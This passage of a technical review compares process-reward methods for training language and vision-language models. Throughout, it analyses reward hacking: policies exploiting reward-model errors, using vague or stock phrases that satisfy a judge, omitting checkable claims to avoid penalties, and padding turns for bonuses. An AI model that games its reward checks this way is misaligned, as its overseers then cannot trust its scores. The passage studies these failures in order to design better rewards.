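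The product reward did about as well here, at 36.4%, but showed clear reward hacking. On the hard questions, its responses averaged 0.51 from Qwen-PRM, the PRM used in training, but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, another PRM. VeriGate's responses averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models answered fewer than 2% of these questions correctly, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score had not yet led to many correct answers.

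### Ranking failures against each other

PROGRS, another method tested only on text mathematics, uses the PRM in every group. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give each attempt a process score based on its step scores, with a penalty for abrupt changes between nearby steps. To remove the PRM's average bonus for wrong answers, they subtract the average process score of the group's wrong attempts from the score of each wrong attempt. Correct attempts keep their full score. The method then multiplies each resulting score by a constant and adds it to the usual outcome advantage.

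In one of the paper's examples, the task is to maximise an expression in four variables. The policy's solution is fluently written, but it assumes that all four variables are equal and reaches the wrong maximum. The PRM gives this attempt 0.736, compared with an average of 0.643 for the wrong attempts in the group. The attempt therefore gets a bonus of only 0.093, and a wrong attempt scoring below 0.643 would get a penalty.

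The model can still learn from failed attempts in this scheme, even if the whole group fails. PROGRS also doesn't divide the process scores by their spread, so a gap of 0.01 between two failures doesn't become a large update. But the fluent solution above would still be reinforced in a group of failures, because the PRM scores it above average. The score also applies to the whole attempt, so it doesn't identify the bad step.

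PROGRS raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to 74.9% on MATH-500 with eight attempts per question. DAPO, an outcome-only variant of GRPO, reached 68.4% with eight attempts and 69.7% with sixteen. Without the centring, PROGRS fell to 67.8%, below both DAPO scores.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract a baseline only from the wrong attempts. This removes a general push towards wrong answers, so it changes what the policy learns on average. They argue that centring leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces its noise, which would be true if they subtracted the same baseline from every attempt. Their own results support the view that their method changes the expected update. With four attempts per question, subtracting one average from the whole group gave 63.8% on MATH-500, and centring only the wrong attempts gave 74.1%.

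The gains were less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter policy. PROGRS did better than an outcome-only run on MATH-500, but on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, it scored 57.0% and the outcome-only run scored 66.0%. Its efficiency figures also leave out most of the computation needed to run the PRM.

### Crediting a solution by its weakest step

PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, needs no checked answers, although it works better with a few. It reweights the step rewards so that they add up to roughly the lowest PRM score in the solution. The earlier answer with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 therefore earns about 0.3, however many easy steps the policy adds. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a policy can't offset a wrong step with a few high-scoring ones, as it can when the rewards are summed without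 reweighting.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on text mathematics, training with summed rewards collapsed by step 25, while PURE stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.3% with PRM rewards alone and 48.3% with checked answers alone. With PRM rewards plus checked answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems, it averaged 53.3%.

PURE can learn from every failed attempt because the PRM scores attempts without needing the correct answer. But the policy can then exploit the PRM's errors. With PRM rewards alone, accuracy dropped sharply around training step 270 while the process reward kept rising. Taking the lowest step score can't correct a PRM that approves a wrong step. It can also favour short solutions, because each additional step is another chance to lower the minimum.

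### Rewarding good steps in failed attempts

*PRPO* argues that using only the lowest score discards most of the PRM's information about the other steps. Its own method splits each response at five points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token. It converts each segment's PRM score p to (p − 0.5)/0.289, then adds the response's outcome reward minus the group's average. The outcome thus shifts the whole distribution of step advantages up or down, which the paper calls aligning the two distributions. This method, too, was tested only on text mathematics.

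Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with outcome rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure. The group's average reward is −0.5, so the shift is +1.5 for a correct attempt and −0.5 for a wrong one.

| Segment's PRM score | Advantage in a correct attempt | Advantage in a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +2.88 | +0.88 |
| 0.1 | +0.12 | −1.88 |

A good segment in a failed attempt is therefore still reinforced. Of these methods, this one assigns credit most finely, but it also relies most on the PRM. If every attempt fails, the shift is zero, so nothing offsets a high PRM score for a fluent mistake.

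PRPO is meant to stop a model from exploiting its reward by cutting responses short. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on process advantages alone, its responses shrank to meaningless strings. The outcome shift did not always prevent a collapse. In one run that normalised the PRM scores using the current rollouts instead of fixed numbers, accuracy rose to 64.0% and then fell to almost zero from the sixth pass over the data.

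The method's results also depend strongly on where it divides the response. Splitting at uncertain tokens gave 64.4% on the MATH test set, splitting into equal lengths gave 29.8%, and splitting at random points gave 2.4%. Running the PRM increased the time for each training step from 47 to 81 seconds, and hosting it took eight extra GPUs.

PRPO's 64.4% compares with 61.2% for GRPO on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. But PURE reached 64.2%, and adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward, as in URSA's failed experiment, reached 64.0%. The test has 500 problems, so PRPO solved two more than the plain average did. The plain average did worse on the harder AIME 2024 competition problems. With eight tries per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 27% of them after training with the plain average, 37% after GRPO and 47% after PRPO, though the set has only 30 problems.

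## Perceval and the penalty for misreading the image

When a math problem gives its numbers in an image rather than in text, the policy has to read them off the image first. If it misreads them, every later step can still follow logically from the wrong numbers. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which VisualPRM rewarded a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that is not in the picture.

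A model can also misread an image and still answer correctly. *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026) includes a bar-chart question about how many items sold more than 3 units in at least one store. The response reads 9 units for the violin and concludes that all seven items qualify. Reading 5 instead would have led to the same answer and the same outcome reward.

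Such errors are common. *Do You See Me* (2025) found visual perception errors in 29.0% of the responses in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the correct final answer, and only 54.8% of those responses were free of errors of any kind. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) gives an example of the reverse, in which a response describes the image accurately but reaches a wrong answer through faulty reasoning.

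### How Perceval finds a misreading

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces Perceval, a PRM that checks only what a response claims about the image. Most of its training questions ask about specific objects in large images, and a smaller share are mathematics or general questions. Qwen2.5-VL answered each question three times, and a stronger model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the responses for claims that contradict the image. Perceval, itself a Qwen2.5-VL model with 3 or 7 billion parameters, learned to reproduce those checks. It learned only from mistakes that a model had actually made, whereas URSA's PRM also trained on misreadings that Gemini had inserted.

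Given an image, a question and a response, Perceval writes an analysis of each claim. It then outputs either "The response is correct." or a list of the phrases that contain errors, copied word for word. The training program searches the response for each phrase and marks its tokens. If Perceval paraphrases a phrase, the search finds nothing and the error goes unmarked.

In the umbrella and hat example, Perceval should mark the words that put the hat bar at 6, but not the subtraction 14 − 6 = 8, because that step makes no new claim about the image. A Monte Carlo label would tend to penalise both steps. Perceval also ignores faulty logic, which only the outcome reward can penalise.

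### Less credit or more blame

Min and colleagues train with GRPO and an outcome reward, then adjust the advantage A of each token:

A′ = A − α × m × |A|

Here m is 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. A marked token therefore receives A(1 − α) if A is positive and A(1 + α) if A is negative.

Suppose two of four attempts at the umbrella question reach the right answer, 5, so the correct attempts have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. One correct attempt misreads the bars as 15 and 10. With α = 0.5, the words stating those two readings get an advantage of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.5, and the rest of the response keeps +1. One wrong attempt misreads the hat bar as 6. The words stating that reading get −1 × (1 + 0.5) = −1.5, and the rest of the response keeps −1.

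The misreadings in the correct attempt still have a positive advantage, so the update makes them more likely, though less strongly than the words around them. In their main experiments, Min and colleagues set α to 0.1, which leaves such words with 90% of their credit.

Because the penalty comes after GRPO's normalisation, it keeps its intended size, unlike the one in PS-GRPO. But the penalty is proportional to |A|, which is zero when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails. If the policy always answers an easy question correctly while misreading the chart, those misreadings go unpenalised.

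Another token-level method, *PRPO* (Perception-Reinforced Policy Optimization, unrelated to the text method with the same abbreviation), adjusts each token's advantage by how much the token depends on the image. This differs from Perceval's test because a misreading can depend on the image as much as a correct reading does.

### Exploits that remain

Perceval can lower a token's advantage, by withholding credit or adding a penalty, but can never raise it. Padding a response with accurate descriptions of the image therefore earns no bonus. The safe opening steps that URSA's policy learned to write before a bad calculation earn none either, because a wrong answer has a negative advantage regardless of how Perceval rates its description.

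A policy can still avoid the penalty without reading images better. It can make fewer claims that Perceval can check, for instance by writing that the umbrella bar is "clearly taller" instead of giving its value, or by answering without describing the image. It can also keep making the kinds of misreadings that Perceval misses, since the words in them receive the full advantage.

Work on text models provides some evidence of this problem. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that strict penalties for false claims can lead a policy to shorten its output. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only precision, the share of claims that were correct, raised it by 24.7 percentage points. But the trained model's responses won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward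 for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in precision.

The checker in *Grounding the Score* has a similar gap. The policy lists the visual fact that each step relies on, and a separate model extracts facts from the image. If the two lists disagree, the method pulls the scores of the visual steps towards neutral. A step that lists no visual fact keeps its full score, and the paper acknowledges that a policy can under-report what it takes from the image. The experiments used the method only to judge and select finished answers, but in training a policy could protect the score of a doubtful step by listing no visual fact for it.

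Perceval's penalty is mild by comparison, and the policy usually needs to read the image to earn the outcome reward. Min and colleagues also give an example in which the policy trained with Perceval says more about the image than the one trained with GRPO alone. Asked whether a blue truck is to the left or right of a white vehicle, the GRPO policy immediately says left. The Perceval policy first locates the white vehicle near a building with a red roof, then correctly places the truck to its right. The paper doesn't report the number of claims per response before and after training, so it's unclear whether this example is typical.

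### Results with Perceval

Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL policies with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each with a Perceval of the same size. They applied the penalty only to perception questions and used ordinary GRPO for the rest, including mathematics. V\* tests whether a model can find small details in large images, BLINK covers basic visual skills such as judging depth, and MME-RealWorld and RealWorldQA use practical scenes. The scores are percentages.

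| Benchmark | 3B, untrained | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, untrained | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 60.7 | 80.1 | 83.3 | 62.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK | 46.9 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 48.6 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| MMStar | 52.1 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| MME-RealWorld | 41.7 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 43.0 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| RealWorldQA | 63.4 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 60.6 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
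| Math-Vision | 21.4 | 23.4 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| MathVista | 61.6 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| ChartQA | 83.1 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Perceval beat GRPO on seven of the eight benchmarks at each size, by an average of 1.7 points for the smaller policy and 1.1 for the larger. That consistency is better evidence than any single gain. V\* has 191 images, so the lead there is six questions for the smaller policy and four for the larger. The Math-Vision scores appear to be based on 304 questions rather than the full 3,040, which would make the lead nine questions at each size.

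Min and colleagues attribute the gains in mathematics to better reading of diagrams, since Perceval never intervened on the mathematics questions in training. This explanation is plausible, but the larger policy did worse on ChartQA, which depends most directly on reading the image.

They also varied the penalty for the smaller policy:

| α | V\* | RealWorldQA | Math-Vision | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
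| 0 (GRPO) | 80.1 | 62.2 | 23.4 | 83.3 |
| 0.03 | 81.7 | 63.1 | 22.7 | 84.4 |
| 0.1 | 83.3 | 64.9 | 26.3 | 85.0 |
| 0.3 | 78.5 | 61.8 | 22.0 | 84.6 |

At α = 0.3, the policy did worse than with GRPO alone on three of the four benchmarks. Min and colleagues explain that Perceval marks whole phrases, so a strong penalty also falls on harmless words such as articles and prepositions. False alarms could have the same effect. The ChartQA score at α = 0.1 is 85.0 here but 86.5 in the main results for the same setting, a difference nearly as large as some of the effects being measured.

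The best strength may also depend on the task. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) adds a separate perception reward to GRPO. It found that a small weight on that reward worked better for mathematics, while a larger one worked better for MMStar and HallusionBench.

### How often Perceval is wrong

Min and colleagues don't report Perceval's accuracy against human labels. A comparable checker, trained for *Grounding the Score*, reached 67.5 on VisualProcessBench, where guessing scores about 50.

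Another experiment provides some indirect evidence that Perceval's marks are useful. Min and colleagues cut a response just before the first marked phrase, let the policy continue from there, and repeated this up to 16 times. The smaller policy scored 89.5% on V\* this way, compared with 85.9% for majority voting over 16 attempts. On BLINK the lead was only one point.

The paper includes what it calls a test for reward hacking. During training, the share of responses in which Perceval found an error fell and then levelled off. Min and colleagues argue that a policy learning to get errors past Perceval would have pushed the share down further, so they take the plateau as confirmation that the improvement is genuine.

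The plateau can't confirm that, because the measurement comes from Perceval itself. A policy that had learned to avoid half of Perceval's checks would also show a fall and then a plateau, while the fall would continue if the policy kept getting better at reading images. Telling these cases apart would require checking the unmarked responses against the images.

In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot policy acted on the wrong object more often as training went on, even though the learned visual reward separated successes from failures and task success rose. Most early failures made little progress and scored low. Handling the wrong object looked like progress, so it scored higher than the attempts it was compared with. *CriticHack* recommends checking how a reward scores the starting policy's failures before training. For Perceval, people could label the misreadings in the starting policy's responses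 and count how many of each kind Perceval misses.

### PaLMR's stricter gate

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PaLMR*, also reward agreement between the reasoning and the image, but they judge the response as a whole. Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a detailed description of each image without seeing the question, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B supplies a reference response, chosen from several attempts. During training, a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, compares each new response with the reference. It relies on Gemini's description because it doesn't see the image. The reward is

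R = V × (0.9 × answer + 0.1 × format)

where V is 1 if the judge prefers the new response and 0 otherwise. A correct answer that fails this comparison earns nothing.

The two methods treat the same four attempts differently. The table covers the case where all four use the right format, PaLMR's judge rejects both misreadings, and Perceval marks them with α = 0.1.

| Attempt | PaLMR's reward | PaLMR's advantage, all words | Perceval, misread words | Perceval, other words |
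|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, accurate reading | 1.0 | +1.72 | – | +1 |
| Correct answer, misreading | 0 | −0.65 | +0.9 | +1 |
| Wrong answer, accurate reading | 0.1 | −0.42 | – | −1 |
| Wrong answer, misreading | 0 | −0.65 | −1.1 | −1 |

PaLMR discourages a correct answer that rests on a misreading of the image, while Perceval still reinforces it. However, PaLMR also discourages the rest of that response, including correct steps. PaLMR can learn from a group in which every answer is wrong, because an accurate reading still earns a reward of 0.1, but the judge's scores alone then determine the direction of the update.

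The judge's verdict is also a looser measure than accuracy, since a response only has to beat the reference. One of Li and colleagues' examples is a question that requires forecasting Pakistan's inflation from a chart. The reference response discusses the pandemic and economic policy without using the chart, and answers 6–8%. A response could misread several points on the chart's line and still be better than the reference.

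The judge is instructed to prefer the response that fits the description, but also to consider depth, creativity and level of detail. Policies trained with the visual score wrote longer responses than those trained with GRPO alone. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy starts by analysing the image. A judge that favours detail could also make responses longer, although this one is told to disregard length.

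Some pressure towards detail may be useful because it discourages the model from making fewer claims. *Perception-R1* (2025), an earlier method, applies this pressure more directly. A language model checks which of a list of visual facts the response reflects, and leaving one out lowers the reward. Matching keywords instead can introduce new shortcuts, according to *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Li and colleagues chose to have judges compare responses because they found that judges scored partly correct responses unreliably when shown one at a time.

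PaLMR trained on 4,728 questions from 19 datasets. The results for two starting models are:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PaLMR | Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-VL-8B, PaLMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 57.8 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| HallusionBench | 66.7 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| MathVerse (vision only) | 45.9 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| MMStar | 66.0 | 67.1 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| MathVista | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 78.3 |

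The largest gain with the older model came on HallusionBench, which fits the aim of the method, but the advantage nearly disappeared with the newer model. Li and colleagues explain that the references came from the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the comparison no longer separated good responses from bad ones and the method fell back to ordinary GRPO. The same could happen to any policy that improves enough during training, unless someone replaces the references.

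PaLMR has no dedicated test for reward hacking, but Li and colleagues compared their gate with two softer rewards. One adds a bonus of 0.5 when a response is both correct and faithful to the image, and the other is a weighted sum in which the visual score counts for 20%. They report that accuracy on MathVerse fluctuated more during training with the softer rewards, and suggest that the policies trained with them bypassed the image. The final scores hardly support a strong claim. Over the four benchmarks in this comparison, the gate averaged 61.9%, the bonus 61.6%, the weighted sum 61.4% and GRPO about 61%.

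Unlike Min and colleagues, they compared their judge with people, and it agreed with human verdicts on visual errors more than 88% of the time across 100 responses to geometry problems. When the judge didn't write out its reasoning before the verdict, agreement fell to about 60%, and the trained policy's MMMU score dropped to 57.3%, below GRPO's. The written reasoning made each training step 37.5% slower than GRPO's. But all 100 responses came from the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the agreement figure doesn't show how accurately the judge assesses responses from a policy that has trained on its verdicts for 20 passes over the data.

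## Rewards for each turn in VAGEN, GUI-Shepherd and FrameThinker

Perceval and PaLMR score responses about an image that stays the same, so a policy that misreads a bar chart can look at the same chart again. When a policy works in turns, each action brings a new image, so a mistake changes the next image the policy receives. If an agent operating a phone opens the Calculator instead of the Clock, its next screenshot shows the Calculator. The right action is now to go back, which would have been wrong one turn earlier. The reward for each turn therefore has to depend on both the action and the situation that earlier actions created.

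The policy also decides how many turns to take, so if every turn earns a reward, it can collect more reward by taking more turns, whether or not they help. VAGEN and GUI-Shepherd reward what the policy does in a turn, and both improved their policies. FrameThinker tried rewarding the number of turns, and training collapsed.

### How VAGEN scores a turn

In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write a description of the current state, its reasoning, a prediction of the state its action will lead to, and then the action in every turn.

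VAGEN uses five environments. In Sokoban the policy pushes a box onto a target, and in FrozenLake it crosses a small grid without falling into a hole. In Navigation it has to find an object in a simulated home, in PrimitiveSkill it controls a robot arm, and in the last task it writes SVG code that reproduces a drawing. The policy can make several moves in one turn, so attempts are short, with at most two turns for SVG, four for Navigation and three for the others.

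The reward for a turn is

r = 0.5 × description + 0.5 × prediction + 0.5 × layout + task reward

where the first two scores run from 0 to 1 and the layout score is 1 if the response follows the template. In the two grid games, Navigation and PrimitiveSkill, success adds 10, and each unfinished step costs 0.1.

The training program turns object positions from the simulator into text such as "box0 is above and on the right side of the player". The judge, GPT-4.1 nano, compares the policy's description with this text, without looking at the image, and answers yes or no. For the robot arm, it accepts coordinates within 10 units of the true ones. Wang and colleagues first tried CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image, but found it too insensitive to small differences in position.

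With these facts, the judge has a much easier task than a PRM that has to read the image itself, but the method only works where a program can supply the facts.

The rewards still favour extra turns. Before discounting and the small penalty, a FrozenLake policy with perfect descriptions and predictions earns 10 + 2 × 1.5 = 13 if it wins in two turns and 14.5 if it wins in three. A loss after three turns earns at most 4.5, so the turn limit keeps every loss well below a win. Without the limit, a policy could earn 13.5 from nine turns of perfect descriptions and predictions without reaching the goal.

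### An advantage for each turn

GRPO fits this setting poorly because two attempts that differ in the first turn receive different images in the second. Wang and colleagues argue that comparing such varied attempts would take too many samples, so they use PPO, which has a network called the critic that predicts rewards. They also exclude the tokens of images and other observations from the update, since the policy didn't generate them.

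Their basic version, VAGEN-Base, has no judge. It adds up the rewards of the whole attempt and attaches the total to the last token, so the signal has to travel back through every turn. The full version adds the judge's scores and a method called Bi-Level GAE, which first calculates an advantage for each turn:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

Here Vₜ is the critic's prediction at the end of the policy's response in turn t, before that turn's reward arrives. After the last turn, both V and A are zero. As before, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how much a later turn's advantage contributes to the advantages of earlier turns.

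Suppose an attempt has three turns with rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, because the policy gets the description and the prediction wrong in the second turn. The critic predicts 3, 2 and 1 at the ends of the three responses. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the calculation is:

| Turn | Reward r | Critic's prediction V | δ | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | +0.5 | +0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
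| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The attempt's total reward is 3.5, above the critic's prediction of 3, but the second turn still gets a negative advantage. StepGRPO and PS-GRPO can't assign credit this way because they use one number per response.

A second calculation passes the advantage from the last token of the turn back to its earlier tokens. The critic's predictions and the KL penalty can give tokens within the turn different advantages. The judge's scores apply to whole turns, so any finer credit depends on how well the critic predicts rewards.

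### What the turn rewards added

The scores are success rates, except for SVG, where they measure how similar the drawings are.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | PrimitiveSkill | SVG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Free reasoning, no template | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Template (VAGEN-Base) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
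| Template, judge and Bi-Level GAE | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Most of the improvement came before the judge was added. Training with free reasoning raised the average from 0.21 to 0.67, and requiring a description and a prediction raised it to 0.76, just above the 0.75 that Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-5. The judge and Bi-Level GAE together added 0.06, more than half of which came from Sokoban. The SVG result doesn't involve the judge, because a drawing task has no changing world to predict.

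The gain in PrimitiveSkill may come from only two more successful trials. The scores on all four of its tasks are consistent with eight trials per task, so the two tasks that improved, from 0.88 to 1.00, may each have gone from seven successes to eight.

The full method also raised the Sokoban score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 0.63 to 0.92, but raised that of a 2-billion-parameter InternVL3 only from 0.36 to 0.39. The free-reasoning policy scores 0.57 on Sokoban in the main results and 0.43 in another comparison in the same paper. That gap of 0.14 is nearly as large as the full method's gain of 0.18, so individual results seem to vary a lot, unless the settings differed.

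In ablations comparing success during training, Bi-Level GAE alone gave large but inconsistent gains and could make training unstable when intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate. The judge's reward alone helped consistently, but Wang and colleagues attribute its limited gains to spreading the reward over the whole attempt. Using both together was the most stable.

### Phrases that satisfy the judge

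Some policies learned general phrases that satisfied the judge without describing the situation. Late in training on FrozenLake, one policy predicted "The player will be at the position of the gift" from different positions, including some where the player did not end up at the gift. The judge is instructed to approve any prediction once the player has reached the goal, so this sentence earns the reward whenever the turn ends in success.

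The Navigation instructions have a similar loophole. A combined direction such as "forward-right" passes if it includes the correct main direction, so it can pass whether the object is ahead or to the right. In the paper's examples from late in training, the policy gives "forward-right" for both a lamp on the right and a garbage can straight ahead.

Responses also became shorter and more uniform in training without the judge's reward, so set phrases alone are not evidence of hacking. But Wang and colleagues found the hacking more pronounced with Bi-Level GAE and call the method a double-edged sword. Better credit assignment helps the policy learn whatever earns reward, including phrases that exploit the judge.

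The fix for Sokoban has two parts. First, a language model only converts the policy's text into a list of objects and positions, and a fixed rule compares that list with the true state using an F1 score. A vague sentence then scores poorly because it leaves positions out. Second, the program tracks the policy's most frequent sentences and subtracts 0.1 if the policy repeats one of them when its F1 score is below 0.7, so repeating a correct sentence is not penalized.

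The penalty is small. If the F1 score also serves as the matching score, a stock description with an F1 of 0.6 earns 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 0.2 after the penalty. Wang and colleagues don't compare training with and without the repair, so its effect is unclear.

### GUI-Shepherd and people's judgements of taps

No simulator can determine in general whether a tap on a phone screen was a good action, so *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a PRM on human judgements. The PRM takes the instruction, the screenshot and the agent's action as input, and classifies the action as correct or incorrect.

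The training set has 52,000 actions, half of them correct. Agents running in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks on a simulated phone, produced 26,000 of the actions. The other 26,000 come from AndroidControl, a set of recordings that covers many more apps. People decided whether each action helped to complete the instruction, and the team discarded cases marked as unsure. GPT-4o then wrote explanations for the labels.

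The quality of the labels affected how many tasks the agent completed. In a check of 100 examples, human labels were 98% accurate, and GPT-4o's were 86% or 92% accurate, depending on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues used PRMs trained on these labels to choose among three possible actions in each turn, the agent completed 36.2% of the AndroidWorld tasks with human labels and 33.6% or 34.4% with GPT-4o's, compared with 32.8% without a PRM.

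The reinforcement learning policy and the PRM both start from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built for operating screens. Each turn's reward combines the PRM's output with a score for valid syntax, and PPO propagates it back to earlier turns in an attempt of up to 15 actions.

| Training of UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 32.8% |
| PPO, outcome reward | 37.0% |
| GRPO variant (ARPO), outcome reward | 37.0% |
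| PPO, GUI-Shepherd reward | 40.5% |

The lead over outcome rewards is 3.5 points, or about four of the 116 tasks. The reward includes no check of whether the task succeeded, so the PRM's scores alone trained a better policy than real successes and failures did. In URSA, by contrast, adding PRM scores to the outcome reward made training worse. Human labels may partly explain the difference.

The comparison also favours GUI-Shepherd in two ways. Half of its labels come from AndroidWorld, and Chen and colleagues describe no separation between the tasks used for labelling, training and testing, so the PRM may supply knowledge about the test tasks that an outcome reward can't. Chen and colleagues also initialised the critic with the PRM's weights, which could help even without the PRM's rewards.

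A test on recorded actions measured more directly how much the PRM's mistakes hurt training. AndroidControl contains the correct action for every screen, so it provides an exact reward to compare with GUI-Shepherd's. GRPO with the exact reward raised the share of actions of the right type from 77.5% to 79.6% after 200 training steps. GRPO with GUI-Shepherd achieved about 85% of that gain, reaching 79.3%, but took 375 steps. The screens in this test came from recordings, though, so the policy's mistakes never led it to a screen that the PRM might judge badly.

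The same recordings suggest that GUI-Shepherd adds little when it only selects actions. When it chose among three candidates, the share of correct action types rose from 77.4% to 81.1%, but the policy reached 80.8% by ranking the candidates with its own probabilities.

### Detours, progress and milestones

Judging each action in its context can give an agent more reward for making a mistake and fixing it than for making no mistake, the same problem as with the bicycle that rode in circles. Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to count an action as correct if it repairs an earlier error, such as returning to the home screen after opening the wrong app. Suppose a correct action gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, as in their experiment with recordings. An agent that opens the Clock at once gets 1, while one that opens the Calculator, goes home and then opens the Clock gets 0 + 1 + 1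 = 2.

Deducting 1 for an incorrect action would bring the detour's total back to 1. The instructions also reject actions that make no progress or get stuck in a loop, which limits how long a detour can keep adding reward. Chen and colleagues don't report whether their agent took more actions per task after training.

*GUI-PRA* (2025) identifies another weakness of this kind of PRM, which can miss small details because it judges a screen in a single look. GUI-PRA instead uses an agent that inspects the screen with visual tools before judging it. The paper reports an average gain of 5.0 points over standard PRMs on AndroidWorld.

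*ProgRM* (2025) trains a model to predict how far an agent has come towards its goal and bases the turn reward on this prediction. An algorithm creates the training labels automatically using the longest common subsequence, the longest series of items that two sequences contain in the same order. On a set of Android tasks drawn from WikiHow, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained by imitation or with an outcome reward. Rewarding each turn for the change in predicted progress, as a potential-based bonus would, instead of its level removes the incentive for detours. Milestone rewards replace the predicted progress with specific events. For example, VAGEN adds 2 × (stage + 1) when the robot arm completes a stage of its task. A simulator can check such events exactly, but someone has to define them for every task.

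### What FrameThinker's extra turns earned

*FrameThinker* (He, Qu et al., 2025) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about long videos, starting from a few frames spread over the video. In each turn, the policy can request more frames from a chosen interval, look up the frame number for a time such as 0:13, or give its answer. It first learned the syntax for these actions from 2,392 examples and then trained with GRPO, using eight attempts per question and no KL penalty.

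In an experiment described in the appendix, He and colleagues encouraged the policy to investigate longer by adding a bonus to the reward of 1 for a correct answer:

R_action = k × (T − 1)

T is the number of turns, including the final answer, so the policy earns a bonus of k for every turn before the answer. The value of k was 0.2, and the total bonus was capped at 0.6. The unconditional form gave the bonus to every attempt, while the conditional form gave it only to attempts with correct answers.

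| Turns | Wrong answer, unconditional | Wrong answer, conditional | Correct answer, both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 4 or more | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, but the unconditional form can still give a higher expected reward to a policy that is right less often. Suppose a policy is right half the time when it answers at once, for an expected reward of 0.5. If it instead made three arbitrary frame requests and guessed among six options without using the frames, its expected reward would be 1/6 + 0.6, or about 0.77.

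The conditional form removes that gain, because the same guess would earn only 1.6/6, or 0.27. But longer attempts can earn more reward even when they make the answers less accurate. Four turns earn more than one as long as accuracy stays above 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of its original level. A policy whose accuracy fell from 50% to 32% with four turns would still earn slightly more.

GRPO strengthens the incentive. If all eight attempts are correct, and one takes four turns while the other seven take two, the four-turn attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 in both forms, however small k is. If all eight are wrong, the unconditional form produces the same advantages, while the conditional form gives every attempt an advantage of zero.

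### How training collapsed

At first, the bonus seemed to work. In the unconditional run, the average number of turns rose above three, but around training step 270 both the number of turns and the response length suddenly dropped. In an example of the resulting behavior, the policy only repeated its next action where it should have written its reasoning. It wrote just enough valid syntax to get another turn, then answered at random.

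The conditional run collapsed in the same way, but earlier, around step 170. He et al. conclude that rewarding the number of turns makes training unstable even when the answer has to be correct. They explain that credit assignment over many turns is already difficult, and that the bonus pushes the policy towards longer attempts instead of coherent reasoning.

Reward hacking explains the rise in turns better than the collapse. A policy that had learned to collect the bonus would keep taking four turns, but this one ended up taking fewer and so lost part of its reward. The earlier collapse of the conditional run is also hard to explain by hacking alone, since random guessing earns much less in that run. More likely, the bonus pushed the policy into a region where training broke down. The lack of a KL penalty may have made this more likely, though He and colleagues also omitted it from their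 successful runs.

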